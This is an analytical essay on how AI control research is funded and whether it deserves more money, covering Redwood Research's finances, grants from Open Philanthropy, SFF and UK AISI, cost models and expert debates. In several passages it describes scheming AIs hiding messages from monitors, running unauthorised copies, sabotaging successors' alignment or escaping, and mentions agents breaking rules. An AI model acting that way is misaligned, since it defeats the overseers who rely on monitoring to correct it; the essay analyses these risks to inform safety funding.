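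Some of the 2022 grant may have paid for control research anyway. Open Philanthropy made that grant in August 2022, and 18 months from then is February 2024, after Redwood had published its first control paper. The 2023 grant is even harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026), an entry in an unofficial database, dates it to June 2023, about when Redwood was changing direction.

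Open Philanthropy also had close ties to Redwood. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, sat on it until August 2024, and her question had led Greenblatt to work on control. The grants are therefore weak evidence that an independent funder judged control promising.

### What Redwood spent

ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* summarises Redwood's tax filings for its first four years:

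| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $11.97 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $9.40 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.01 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

Contributions from 2021 to 2023 exceeded Open Philanthropy's grants in those years by about $9.9 million, so other donors presumably gave more than a quarter of the money. Longterm Wiki lists one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make.

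Redwood's filings show that its expenses fell by 77% between 2023 and 2024, just after it named AI control. The filings are not a record of spending on control, so the drop does not mean that the field lost most of its budget.

But the earlier expenses covered a larger organisation, which at the time also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for AI safety groups. The 2022 payroll included a "Head of Constellation Operations". Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* puts Redwood's staff at 38 in December 2022, almost four times the estimate for 2025. Four of its technical staff left their posts during 2023.

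Redwood changed its stated mission too. Its 2022 filing said it researched techniques for aligning AI. The later version in Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* instead mentions the risks from powerful AI systems that act against human interests, and techniques for managing those risks while still benefiting from AI. This is a fair description of control, though it doesn't use the word.

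### Dividing up general support

How much of Redwood's general support counts as control funding depends on the accounting rule. None of it counts if grants are classified only by their stated purpose.

Another rule is to assume that Redwood spent its oldest money first. It had taken in $26.0 million by the end of 2022 and had spent $27.7 million by the end of 2023. On this assumption, Redwood had spent all the money from 2021 and 2022 before 2024, so that money could have paid only for the control work done in 2023.

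There wasn't much of that. The research for the first control paper took 8 to 12 person-months, and Greenblatt had already spent about two months on the idea. At $300,000 a year, which is near the top of Redwood's pay in 2023, 14 person-months would cost

(14 / 12) × $300,000 = $350,000

That is less than 3% of Redwood's expenses for the year. Computing, management and office space would raise the total, but control research probably used less than $1 million of the older money.

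Under the same rule, a much larger share of the 2023 grant counts as funding for control. Redwood would have paid for its 2024 work from contributions it received in 2023, 56% of which came from Open Philanthropy. If Redwood spent 80% to 100% of its 2024 budget on control, it spent $2.3 million to $2.9 million, including $1.3 million to $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The rest of the $5.3 million grant was still available for later years.

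A funder might reasonably object to all of this, since a grant that pays the rent frees other money for research, and without the grants of 2021 and 2022 Redwood might not have existed to come up with control. But by that reasoning the early grants would also count towards everything else Redwood's staff went on to do, so the same dollar would be counted under several research agendas.

The filings show even less about what kind of work the money paid for. Redwood spent $2.92 million in 2024, but only $742,000 of it went to salaries, mostly to Greenblatt and Shlegeris. The other $2.18 million could include contractors, computing and rent, but ProPublica's summary doesn't break it down.

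### A year with almost no contributions

Redwood received $9,659 in contributions in 2024, when it was urging AI companies to adopt control. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Transformer, a news outlet, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) Even if all of Redwood's contributions had come from Open Philanthropy, they would have been less than 0.1% of that total.

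Funders hadn't necessarily refused to fund control, since Redwood may not have asked for money. It started the year with $8.3 million in net assets and finished with $6.5 million, enough for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending. Its net assets fell by about $1.1 million less than its loss for the year, which suggests an accounting adjustment outside ordinary income and expenses.

The $12 million shows that hardly any new money went to the group that founded the control agenda. Open Philanthropy may still have funded control in 2024, because Transformer's "oversight" category might include control projects at other organisations.

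### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) named control explicitly and invited applications in 21 research areas. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, more than three times Transformer's figure for 2024, and offered to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations as one of its eight favourite areas. It wanted tests of whether misaligned AIs could collude to subvert human oversight, especially under arrangements such as AI debate, where AIs argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. This is narrower than Redwood's idea of a control evaluation, in which the attacker may be a single AI.

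Several other areas on the list overlap with control, so an applicant could have proposed much the same project under more than one heading. Open Philanthropy also starred research on whether AIs can hide messages in their reasoning, which could let them evade a monitor that reads it. Two unstarred areas covered monitors that read a model's internal activity and tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour.

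Open Philanthropy also warned that control measures could stop working if AIs learned to collude undetected or to tell a test from a real opportunity. It therefore also wanted to fund methods that might work on superintelligence, though it set a high bar for entirely new ones.

Open Philanthropy's grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could fund a single project, a new academic lab, general support for an existing non-profit, or a new non-profit. Applicants could also request money for access to AI models, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of those requests faster.

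Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the total it awarded or a breakdown by area. If it spent $40 million, an equal split would give $1.9 million to each of the 21 areas, or $5 million to each of the eight starred areas if only those were funded. An equal split is unlikely, because *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), the funder's announcement on LessWrong, called the request for proposals partly an experiment to understand demand. If few good applicants proposed control evaluations, starring that area would not have brought it more money.

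Redwood received a $1.1 million grant through this call. Good Ventures, the foundation that distributes much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the grant as support for collaborations with outside researchers on technical AI safety projects related to the call. Given Redwood's interests, much of the money probably went to control, but that description fits projects in any of the 21 areas. The grant is under 3% of the planned $40 million.

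Other recipients have announced their own awards. Granted AI reproduces a university notice that the computer scientist Huan Sun received two grants under the call for research on AI safety. A list built from such notices would over-represent universities that publicise more of their grants, so it would be a poor basis for estimating control's share.

### Other private funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post that classifies the 89 recipients based on their websites, assigns 86% of the money, about $29.5 million, to AI. That total includes policy groups, journalism and forecasting as well as technical research.

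The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list Redwood among its recipients. The list covers only "most" of the final recommendations, so Redwood may have been added later. Redwood also already had $6.5 million, so it may not have applied.

Three recipients have some connection with control. The recommended grants were $548,000 for METR, $919,000 for FAR.AI, and $289,000 for MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. These total $1.76 million, or 5% of the round, all for general support. METR also measures how long a task AIs can complete, FAR.AI does other safety research besides hosting the control conference, and MATS trains people for many fields. Counting the full $1.76 million would therefore overstate control funding, as counting Redwood's early grants would.

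Much of this money is also conditional. The Fund offered $428,000 of METR's total and $719,000 of FAR.AI's as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. Only $609,000 of the three organisations' combined total was unconditional.

The clearest grant for control came from the AI Safety Fund. It went to Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI, to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents from their outward behaviour. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, or about $450,000 each on average. The other projects range from the security of biological research to the oversight of networks of AI agents, so the average is at best a rough guide to the size of Apollo's grant.

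### British government money

UK AISI spends money on control through its own staff and through grants to others. Most of the public figures are for the grants.

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, new backers had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and supported 60. Some of the money came from companies and charities rather than government, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

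Control research was eligible for funding from the start. It was in effect one of the programme's two main challenges, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* listed it as a separate research area. Shlegeris was one of the fund's expert advisers.

The amount of money control researchers received is unclear. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists 11 priority areas, including one for monitoring and red teaming. That area would have received about £2.5 million if UK AISI had divided the money equally among all 11, while control would have received £13.5 million under an equal split between UK AISI's two main challenges. Neither figure is based on the grants themselves. UK AISI has published the full list of recipients, so someone could make a better estimate by reading the 60 project descriptions.

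Even then, some projects would be hard to classify. UK AISI highlights one by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues on designing rules and incentives "for alignment and control". It studies what an AI should remember and what it should deliberately forget, which resembles the old proposal to wipe a boxed AI's memory between sessions. But it also studies how an AI adapts to its users' preferences, which has little to do with an AI trying to subvert its safeguards.

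Another highlighted project comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One part of its planned AI would propose hypotheses and another would check them. The project belongs mainly under alignment because LawZero wants to build a system without hidden aims, though the design looks a little like trusted monitoring.

The government's February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gave £27 million as the total available for research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The difference matters because the February announcement also promised a second round. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

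Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's Challenge Fund also offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. The fund covers safeguards against human misuse as well as control and alignment, so its total wouldn't show how much money went to control.

UK AISI's own staff include separate teams for control, alignment and safeguards, but it does not publish a budget for any of them. If 5 to 15 people there work on control, as assumed in the previous section, and each costs £150,000 a year including overheads, the government spends £0.75 million to £2.25 million a year on them. The cost per person is a guess based on the salary that UK AISI advertised for the leader of its control sub-team.

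### Spending inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published a good deal about their control measures, but apparently no budgets for them. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is public because it went to an outside fund. That is more than twice what Redwood spent in 2024, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI spends on controlling its own agents.

Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the missing sum. Redwood spent about $290,000 per staff member, if its 2024 expenses can be compared with its 2025 staff of roughly ten. At that rate, the 40 control researchers at established groups would cost about $12 million a year. Excluding Redwood's ten and UK AISI's 5 to 15 leaves 15 to 25 people, most of them probably at companies, who would cost $4 million to $7 million a year.

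That estimate is probably too low, because AI companies pay well and their researchers use expensive computing. It is also at least as uncertain as the figure of 40 it is based on. But it suggests that companies already spend more on control research each year than Redwood does.

Operating control measures could cost far more than researching them. If a company spent $1 billion a year running AI agents internally and monitoring added 1% to this, the monitoring would cost $10 million a year, more than three times Redwood's budget for 2024. The company would probably record this as an operating cost rather than as safety research.

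Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers raises the same problem. Three months of their work would cost about $11 million at Redwood's cost per person. If a tenth of that work was on control, control received about $1.1 million that would not appear in any list of grants.

Future funding could be much larger than all of these sums. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for ways to minimise the risks of AI. One thousandth of that, $25 million, would almost equal all of Open Philanthropy's published grants to Redwood. But the foundation hasn't said how quickly it will give the money away, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

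### Documented sums and plausible ranges

Computing credits need a separate entry because researchers can't spend them on salaries. Giving away $100,000 of model access, at list price, may cost a company much less than that, and the researcher might never have bought that much. UK AISI's programme offered credits for cloud computing and AI models on top of its grants, while Open Philanthropy offered money to buy access.

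The rows in the table can't be added together because some are single grants, others are annual costs, and the amounts are in two currencies. The ranges depend on the assumptions above, so the true figures could fall outside them.

| Source of money | Documented sum | Plausible amount for control | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General support** | | | |
| Open Philanthropy to Redwood, 2021–2022 | $20.1 million | Under $1 million | How Redwood divided its spending in 2023 |
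| Open Philanthropy to Redwood, 2023 | $5.3 million | $1.3 million to $5.3 million | Redwood's spending after 2024 |
| Other donors to Redwood, 2021–2023 | About $9.9 million | $1 million to $4 million | Who gave most of it, and for what |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to METR, FAR.AI and MATS, 2025 | $1.76 million, partly conditional | $0 to $1.76 million | How each recipient divides its work |
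| **Grants for research projects** | | | |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, including $1.1 million for Redwood | About $40 million planned | $1.9 million to $5 million | Total awarded, and awards by area |
| Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | £27 million | £2.5 million to £13.5 million | How many of the 60 projects concern control |
| AI Safety Fund to Apollo Research | Part of more than $5 million | About $450,000 | Size of the grant |
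| **Internal budgets** | | | |
| UK AISI's control staff | None published | £0.75 million to £2.25 million a year | Size and cost of the team |
| Control researchers at AI companies | None published | $4 million a year or more | Staff, pay and computing |
| Monitoring of AI agents in use | None published | No sound basis for an estimate | Almost everything |
| **Computing credits** | | | |
| Alignment Project | Offered, with no value published | No sound basis for an estimate | Value, and how much control researchers used |

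## Whether control deserves a larger share

Control has perhaps 5% to 7% of technical safety researchers, but a small field can still have more people than it can use. Suppose the first 10 researchers in a field find cheap safeguards that prevent half of the harm, and the next 40 raise this to 60%. On average, each of the first 10 prevents 5% of the harm, and each of the next 40 prevents 0.25%. Another 40 would probably achieve even less. But a small field can also be so short of people that nobody has tried the obvious ideas.

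A funder therefore needs to know how much adding a researcher or a dollar to control research would reduce risk, and how much adding one elsewhere would.

### A model of the next $10 million

A simple estimate multiplies three factors:

value = s × a × f

Here s is the chance that early useful models scheme, a is the chance that developers adopt a new safeguard if they do, and f is the share of the resulting harm that the safeguard prevents. If s is 20%, a is 50% and f is 10%, the value is 1% of the harm that models would do if they schemed and the safeguard didn't exist. If scheming models would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard, the overall risk falls from 2% to 1.9%.

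The table compares four projects that each cost $10 million. All the numbers are invented. In the last row, s is the chance that AIs with no hidden aims make serious research mistakes that nobody notices, and the harm at stake is assumed to be the same.

| Project | s | a | f | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a cheap monitor | 20% | 80% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Design a strict sandbox | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
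| Make an existing strict sandbox easier to use, so that adoption rises from 10% to 30% | 20% | 20 points more | 30% | 1.2% |
| Catch honest mistakes in AI-written research | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.25% |

Adoption determines how the three control projects rank here. The strict sandbox prevents six times as much harm as the monitor where developers use it, but it ranks last because so few developers would adopt it. The chance of scheming doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for all three projects.

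The chance of scheming does matter when comparing control with work on other risks. If the chance is 20%, catching honest mistakes is worth slightly more than any of the three control projects. If it is 40%, the monitor is worth 1.6% and the more convenient sandbox 2.4%, so both overtake catching honest mistakes. A funder choosing between control and another field therefore has to estimate how likely scheming is, while one who has already chosen control can concentrate on what developers will use.

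The model leaves out what would happen without the grant. If a company has a 70% chance of building the same monitor in time anyway, the grant is worth only 30% of the figure in the table.

### What experts say about priorities

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. It was done for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and 53 of the 515 people invited replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the areas they knew and, for each, rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable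 progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. These are the scores for some areas related to control, with one alignment problem, eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), for comparison:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
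| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 | 4 |

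Control mechanisms ranked 15th among the 76 areas that received enough ratings, and agent monitoring ranked fourth. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the two overlap. The areas closest to boxing ranked lower, mainly because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. They rated preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere as at least as important as control mechanisms, but much harder to make progress on.

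Four people are too few for an exact ranking. If one of them had rated the importance of control mechanisms a point higher, the area would have tied for ninth place. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own fields. They rated generously, with 52 of the 53 giving at least one area a 4 or better for both importance and tractability.

The promise score also doesn't measure the value of an extra dollar. The tractability question comes close, because it is about extra money, but the importance question is about solving the whole problem. An extra $5 million a year would be a large increase for control, whose researchers at established groups may cost about $12 million a year, so it would probably buy more visible progress there than in a field with several times as much funding.

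In another ranking, Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective priorities also differed from the most important ones. The most cost-effective were basic, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while the most important tended to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

The newer *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) asked more directly about changing the allocation of resources, but it did not ask about control. On a scale from −2 to +2, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk rated whether the community should put fewer or more resources into various risks. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, and takeover by people using AI averaged +0.78. The −0.14 average is equivalent to about eight more people answering −1 than +1. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards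 more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

The same people could each choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked 10th of 14. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked near the top.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another and had given them memos arguing for some of the priorities the attendees then endorsed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The commenter also thought the question was ambiguous, since some respondents may have wanted every budget to grow while others divided a fixed one. The first group would have raised the averages, so a score near zero is hard to interpret.

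In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* whether research undervalues alignment to specific values relative to control. One voter called control a waste of time. Another thought control was safer and easier than alignment but less reliable, and preferred a stopgap that gains a few years to a partial alignment solution that could backfire. A third valued both control and alignment to specific values above more popular agendas.

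CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reported that 84% of community voters expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A separate panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split. If the voters are right, developers will find it harder to confirm that a model is aligned, which strengthens the case for control. However, control measures that rely on reading a model's internal activity would also be less effective.

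None of these surveys shows that experts want control to have a particular share of the field. The 2025 survey offers some support for spending more on control, especially on monitoring agents, but the 2026 summit survey suggests that many people in the field would spend additional money outside technical research.

### Whether most of the risk lies elsewhere

The best-known case against prioritising control, Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), argues that scheming by early useful AIs accounts for only a small part of the danger. Wentworth finds a 2% to 20% chance that such an AI schemes successfully "pretty sensible", but expects most of the risk to come from later, more powerful AIs.

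In the failure he considers most typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test this answer on a real superintelligence, so the company trusts it, builds the superintelligence and loses control. This could happen without the AI lying. It might have flattered the researchers by defending their favourite ideas, or learned to produce arguments they found convincing.

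Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing reason to give control less than "say, 20% of total research effort on safety". By the narrow estimate of 750 researchers, 20% would mean 150 people working on control instead of about 40. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was "robustly good", and that sceptics should have to show why it could be ignored. He said he hadn't justified the problem's importance with a detailed quantitative estimate.

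Another commenter tried one, with made-up numbers. Humanity has a 10% chance of disaster with early AI, followed by a 99% chance with superintelligence. A billion dollars would either halve the early risk or reduce the later one to 98%:

| Spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% × 1% = 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% × 1% = 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% × 2% = 1.8% |

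The commenter concluded that control and alignment were both well worth a billion dollars, and that the model was therefore not an argument against control. That is true if there is money for both. But if a funder must choose, alignment does 18 times as much good as control by these numbers, which supports Wentworth's argument.

But the result depends on assuming that a billion dollars would double the chance of surviving superintelligence. To match control, the money would need to raise that chance from 1% to about 1.06%. Nobody knows how easy that would be, even though the increase looks small, and Wentworth says that humanity has no idea how to solve the problem. His argument shows that the later risk may be larger, but it doesn't show that the next dollar would do more to reduce that risk than it would do if spent on control.

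Wentworth's alternatives to control also have to avoid the failures he describes. One critic pointed out that some of these failures are failures of leadership, such as a company never asking its safety team for help, and that the others could ruin any technical research, not just control. Wentworth answered that leaders and regulators can do the right thing more easily when a technical field is well understood. But he agreed that several other areas of safety research had the same weakness to some extent, so moving money from control to those areas would not meet his objection.

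They also disagreed about how scheming and slop interact. Shlegeris thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI were also scheming. Wentworth expected slop to be a problem before scheming was common or competent enough to matter. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were too lenient, which gives Wentworth some support, but the dispute is about more capable models.

Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement, which was over how likely and how tractable early scheming is, but hadn't really debated it. The case for 20% is therefore still mostly a judgement about s.

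### Whether control would remove useful warnings

Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, worries that control could do harm even when it works. He thinks the world already has many ways to resist a takeover, so most of the AIs stopped by control would have failed anyway. But without control, some would first have caused damage that frightened people into acting. If a company stops the attempt quietly, he expects the public to hear only that its safety systems worked as designed.

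He compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People build houses closer to the river because they feel safe, and a large flood then does more damage than it would have without the dam. He adds that this objection does not apply to all boxing, because boxes based on formal methods or theory have a better chance than control of working on more capable AIs.

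A defender of control replied that the most dangerous plans wouldn't produce a visible, medium-sized disaster. An AI that runs unauthorised copies of itself inside a company, or sabotages the alignment of its successor, has good reason to avoid attention. Without control, people might not notice until it was too late. Of the plans the defender listed, only escape seemed likely to cause a stronger public reaction if people caught it later.

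Kulveit thought even quite clever AIs would make mistakes when trying to stay hidden. He also asked who would receive the evidence. A safety team that catches a model may be unable to make its own company stop, while a public accident brings in governments, as crashes did in aviation.

Invented numbers can again illustrate the trade-off. Suppose control removes a 2% risk of takeover by early AIs, but also prevents a public accident that had a 30% chance of happening. Later AIs still pose a 20% risk. If the accident would have led people to cut that risk by a tenth, losing the warning adds 30% × 10% × 20% = 0.6 percentage points of risk, which is less than the 2 points control removes, so control is still worth having. If they would have halved the risk, losing the warning adds 3 points, and control does more harm than good.

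The events of 2026 fit Kulveit's account of companies fairly well. OpenAI carried on after its staff caught agents breaking rules in May, but in September, after the Hugging Face attack had become public, it paused training over a smaller incident. The public accident apparently changed how the company responded to later evidence. However, its response included more monitoring and isolation, so in this case the warning led to more control.

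Letting accidents happen is also a cruel way to inform the public. One commenter called it naively evil to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit replied that he wasn't asking anyone to create accidents. A better remedy would be to publish reports of the attempts that control stops, with enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious they were. A funder persuaded by Kulveit could pay for incident reporting and independent investigations alongside control research.

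### Whether it would speed up dangerous research

A different worry is that control makes dangerous AIs usable. A company that can't trust its AIs may hesitate to give them important work. If control lets it use them safely, it can also use them to build something more dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues more broadly, in *ASI existential risk*, that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

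If controlled AIs speed up work on alignment and superintelligence equally, they don't change which is finished first. For example, if alignment would take 12 more years to solve and superintelligence 8 to build, tripling the speed of both would cut these to 4 years and 2 years and 8 months, so superintelligence would still come first. Several people raised this problem in the discussion of Wentworth's post, and one said they would feel better about control if its advocates also had a plan for a pause.

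The same numbers show why the two might complement each other. Developers would have to pause for four years to let alignment catch up without the AIs' help, but 16 months would be enough if they kept using their AIs for alignment during the pause.

Defenders of control replied that Redwood doesn't propose it as a complete plan, and that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. They also argued that stopping a scheming AI from sabotaging research speeds up dangerous research only to the extent that the AI would have sabotaged that too. A scheming AI may prefer to sabotage safety research, where poor work is harder to recognise. In that case, control would help safety more than capabilities.

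A critic doubted that last point because a superintelligence might also threaten the earlier AIs, which would give them their own reason to slow it down. Nobody has measured which kind of research scheming AIs would sabotage more. For a funder, the objection counts more against general tools for getting better work out of AIs than against ways to detect sabotage of safety research.

### Whether control lasts long enough to matter

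Redwood has always conceded that control won't work on arbitrarily powerful AIs. The reply to Wentworth was slightly more optimistic and suggested that control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models. Even so, control may not be useful for long. *ControlConf 2026* reports that several talks used an early (25th percentile) timeline from a group of AI forecasters, in which AI takes over coding by mid-2028 and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029.

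That would leave about a year in which control matters most. According to the same report, most keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk isn't here yet. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, thought that early AIs couldn't take over the world directly but could do a lot from inside the data centres that run them, such as sabotaging the alignment of their successors.

A year of control could still be worth a lot if the AIs did decades of research in it, such as the 30 years' work in Redwood's example. Its value depends on what the AIs are asked to do. Critics in the Wentworth discussion assumed that the AIs would have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. Defenders described the easier goal of building AIs that are somewhat more capable than people and trustworthy enough to take over safety research, after which developers would no longer need control. One critic accepted that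 this made the plan much better but still thought it required new research ideas from AIs that nobody trusted.

The short window also affects when money is useful. On this timeline, a technique that is ready in 2030 would be too late to help, and one designed for the agents of 2026 might be obsolete by 2028. A funder who takes the timeline seriously should spend soon and choose methods that will still work on AIs that learn while in use or stop reasoning in readable text.

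### Whether developers would pay for it anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for control. An agent that deletes a customer's files loses them business, and one that takes over a data centre could destroy the company. *ControlConf 2026* describes leading developers as already shipping "control-like systems". If companies would develop these systems anyway, a charity could do more good by funding work that nobody can sell.

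This is a strong objection to paying for ordinary monitors, since outside researchers know less about a company's systems than its own engineers do. The objection is weaker for failures that would also harm people outside the company. A catastrophe would harm billions of them, so even a company that weighed its own losses perfectly would spend too little on preventing one.

Companies also have less reason to produce evidence against themselves. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about tests for hidden capabilities, where a developer may benefit from understating what its model can do. The same applies to outside attacks on a company's safeguards, such as Rein's test of Anthropic's monitoring.

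Outside money can also pay for control methods that every developer can use. A company might never publish a good monitor it has built, and its less careful rivals would then go without. Grants for published methods avoid this problem, but they don't help when a rival isn't interested in using them.

### Whether it is wrong to confine an AI

An AI may be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. A critic in the Wentworth discussion called a vast apparatus for extracting work from misaligned AIs a potential "moral horror". The critic would in principle accept some of that in a desperate situation, but not if control was unlikely to save anyone.

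A defender replied that the techniques themselves seemed harmless, unless it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. Reading an AI's output before acting on it needn't hurt the AI. The defender also thought developers should try to learn what AIs want and satisfy it where they can, for instance by keeping a model's weights so they can compensate it later.

This works for an AI that would accept the bargain. The defender admitted that the situation would be pretty bad if the AIs didn't want to work even for the best payment on offer, and that control weakens the AIs' negotiating position. The defender still saw some benefit in control even then, because it lets people enforce an agreement with an AI.

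Much of the moral problem comes from putting the AI to work rather than from monitoring it. A developer that dropped its safeguards out of respect for the AI, but kept it working, would make people less safe without giving the AI much of what it might want. The moral objection is stronger against confinement, because an AI shut away for years with no say might have a real complaint. The objection is a reason to study what AIs want and to develop credible ways of paying them, and it could be a reason not to build some of them at all.

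### If the shortage is of willingness

The hypothesis in the opening talk at the 2026 control conference was that the field is short of companies willing to give up capability, and not short of safety techniques. Redwood Research had made a compatible claim in 2024, that companies needed no fundamental research breakthroughs to meet its standard of control for early, very useful AIs. If both are right, more research on techniques could have little effect, however good it is.

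In the model, a measure's contribution is proportional to a × f, where a is the chance that developers adopt it and f is the share of the harm it would prevent if adopted. If developers have a 10% chance of adopting a safeguard that would prevent 60% of the harm, raising adoption by one percentage point is worth six times as much as raising effectiveness by one point. If the chance of adoption is 90% and the safeguard would prevent only 20% of the harm, one more point of effectiveness is worth four and a half times as much as one more point of adoption. A funder should therefore find out which of the two is lower, then what it would cost to raise it.

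For present systems, the evidence suggests that control is limited mostly by people's willingness to use existing techniques. OpenAI didn't use its chain-of-thought monitors on the July hacking tests, and many users of Claude Code bypassed its permission checks. Later systems may also need defences that nobody has invented yet.

Companies may be unwilling to use a safeguard because it is too slow or inconvenient, and research can fix that. Making a strict sandbox easier to use was the most valuable of the three control projects in the earlier table, and engineers would do most of that work. But if a company refuses even a quick and convenient safeguard because it fears falling behind a rival, more research won't persuade it. Rules that bind both companies might, and so might customers, insurers or courts.

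Several conference talks were about this kind of pressure. Tanya Verma, co-founder of Tinfoil, described secure hardware that would let an outside party audit a company's AI without seeing the company's private work. Larsen's review of plans for slowing AI development found that ways of giving outsiders more influence were unusually valuable. The summit respondents who favoured policy and corporate advocacy over technical research may have had similar reasons, although the survey didn't ask them about control.

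Money may not be the main constraint either. The organisers of the summit survey reported that attendees broadly agreed in their memos that AI safety is short of talented people rather than funds. If so, some of the people hired with a larger control budget would come from other safety work, and the gain from hiring them would be only the difference between what they achieve in control and what they would have achieved in their previous field. Training engineers and security specialists who don't yet work on AI safety would avoid some of this loss, and these are the people who could make safeguards cheap enough for companies to keep running.
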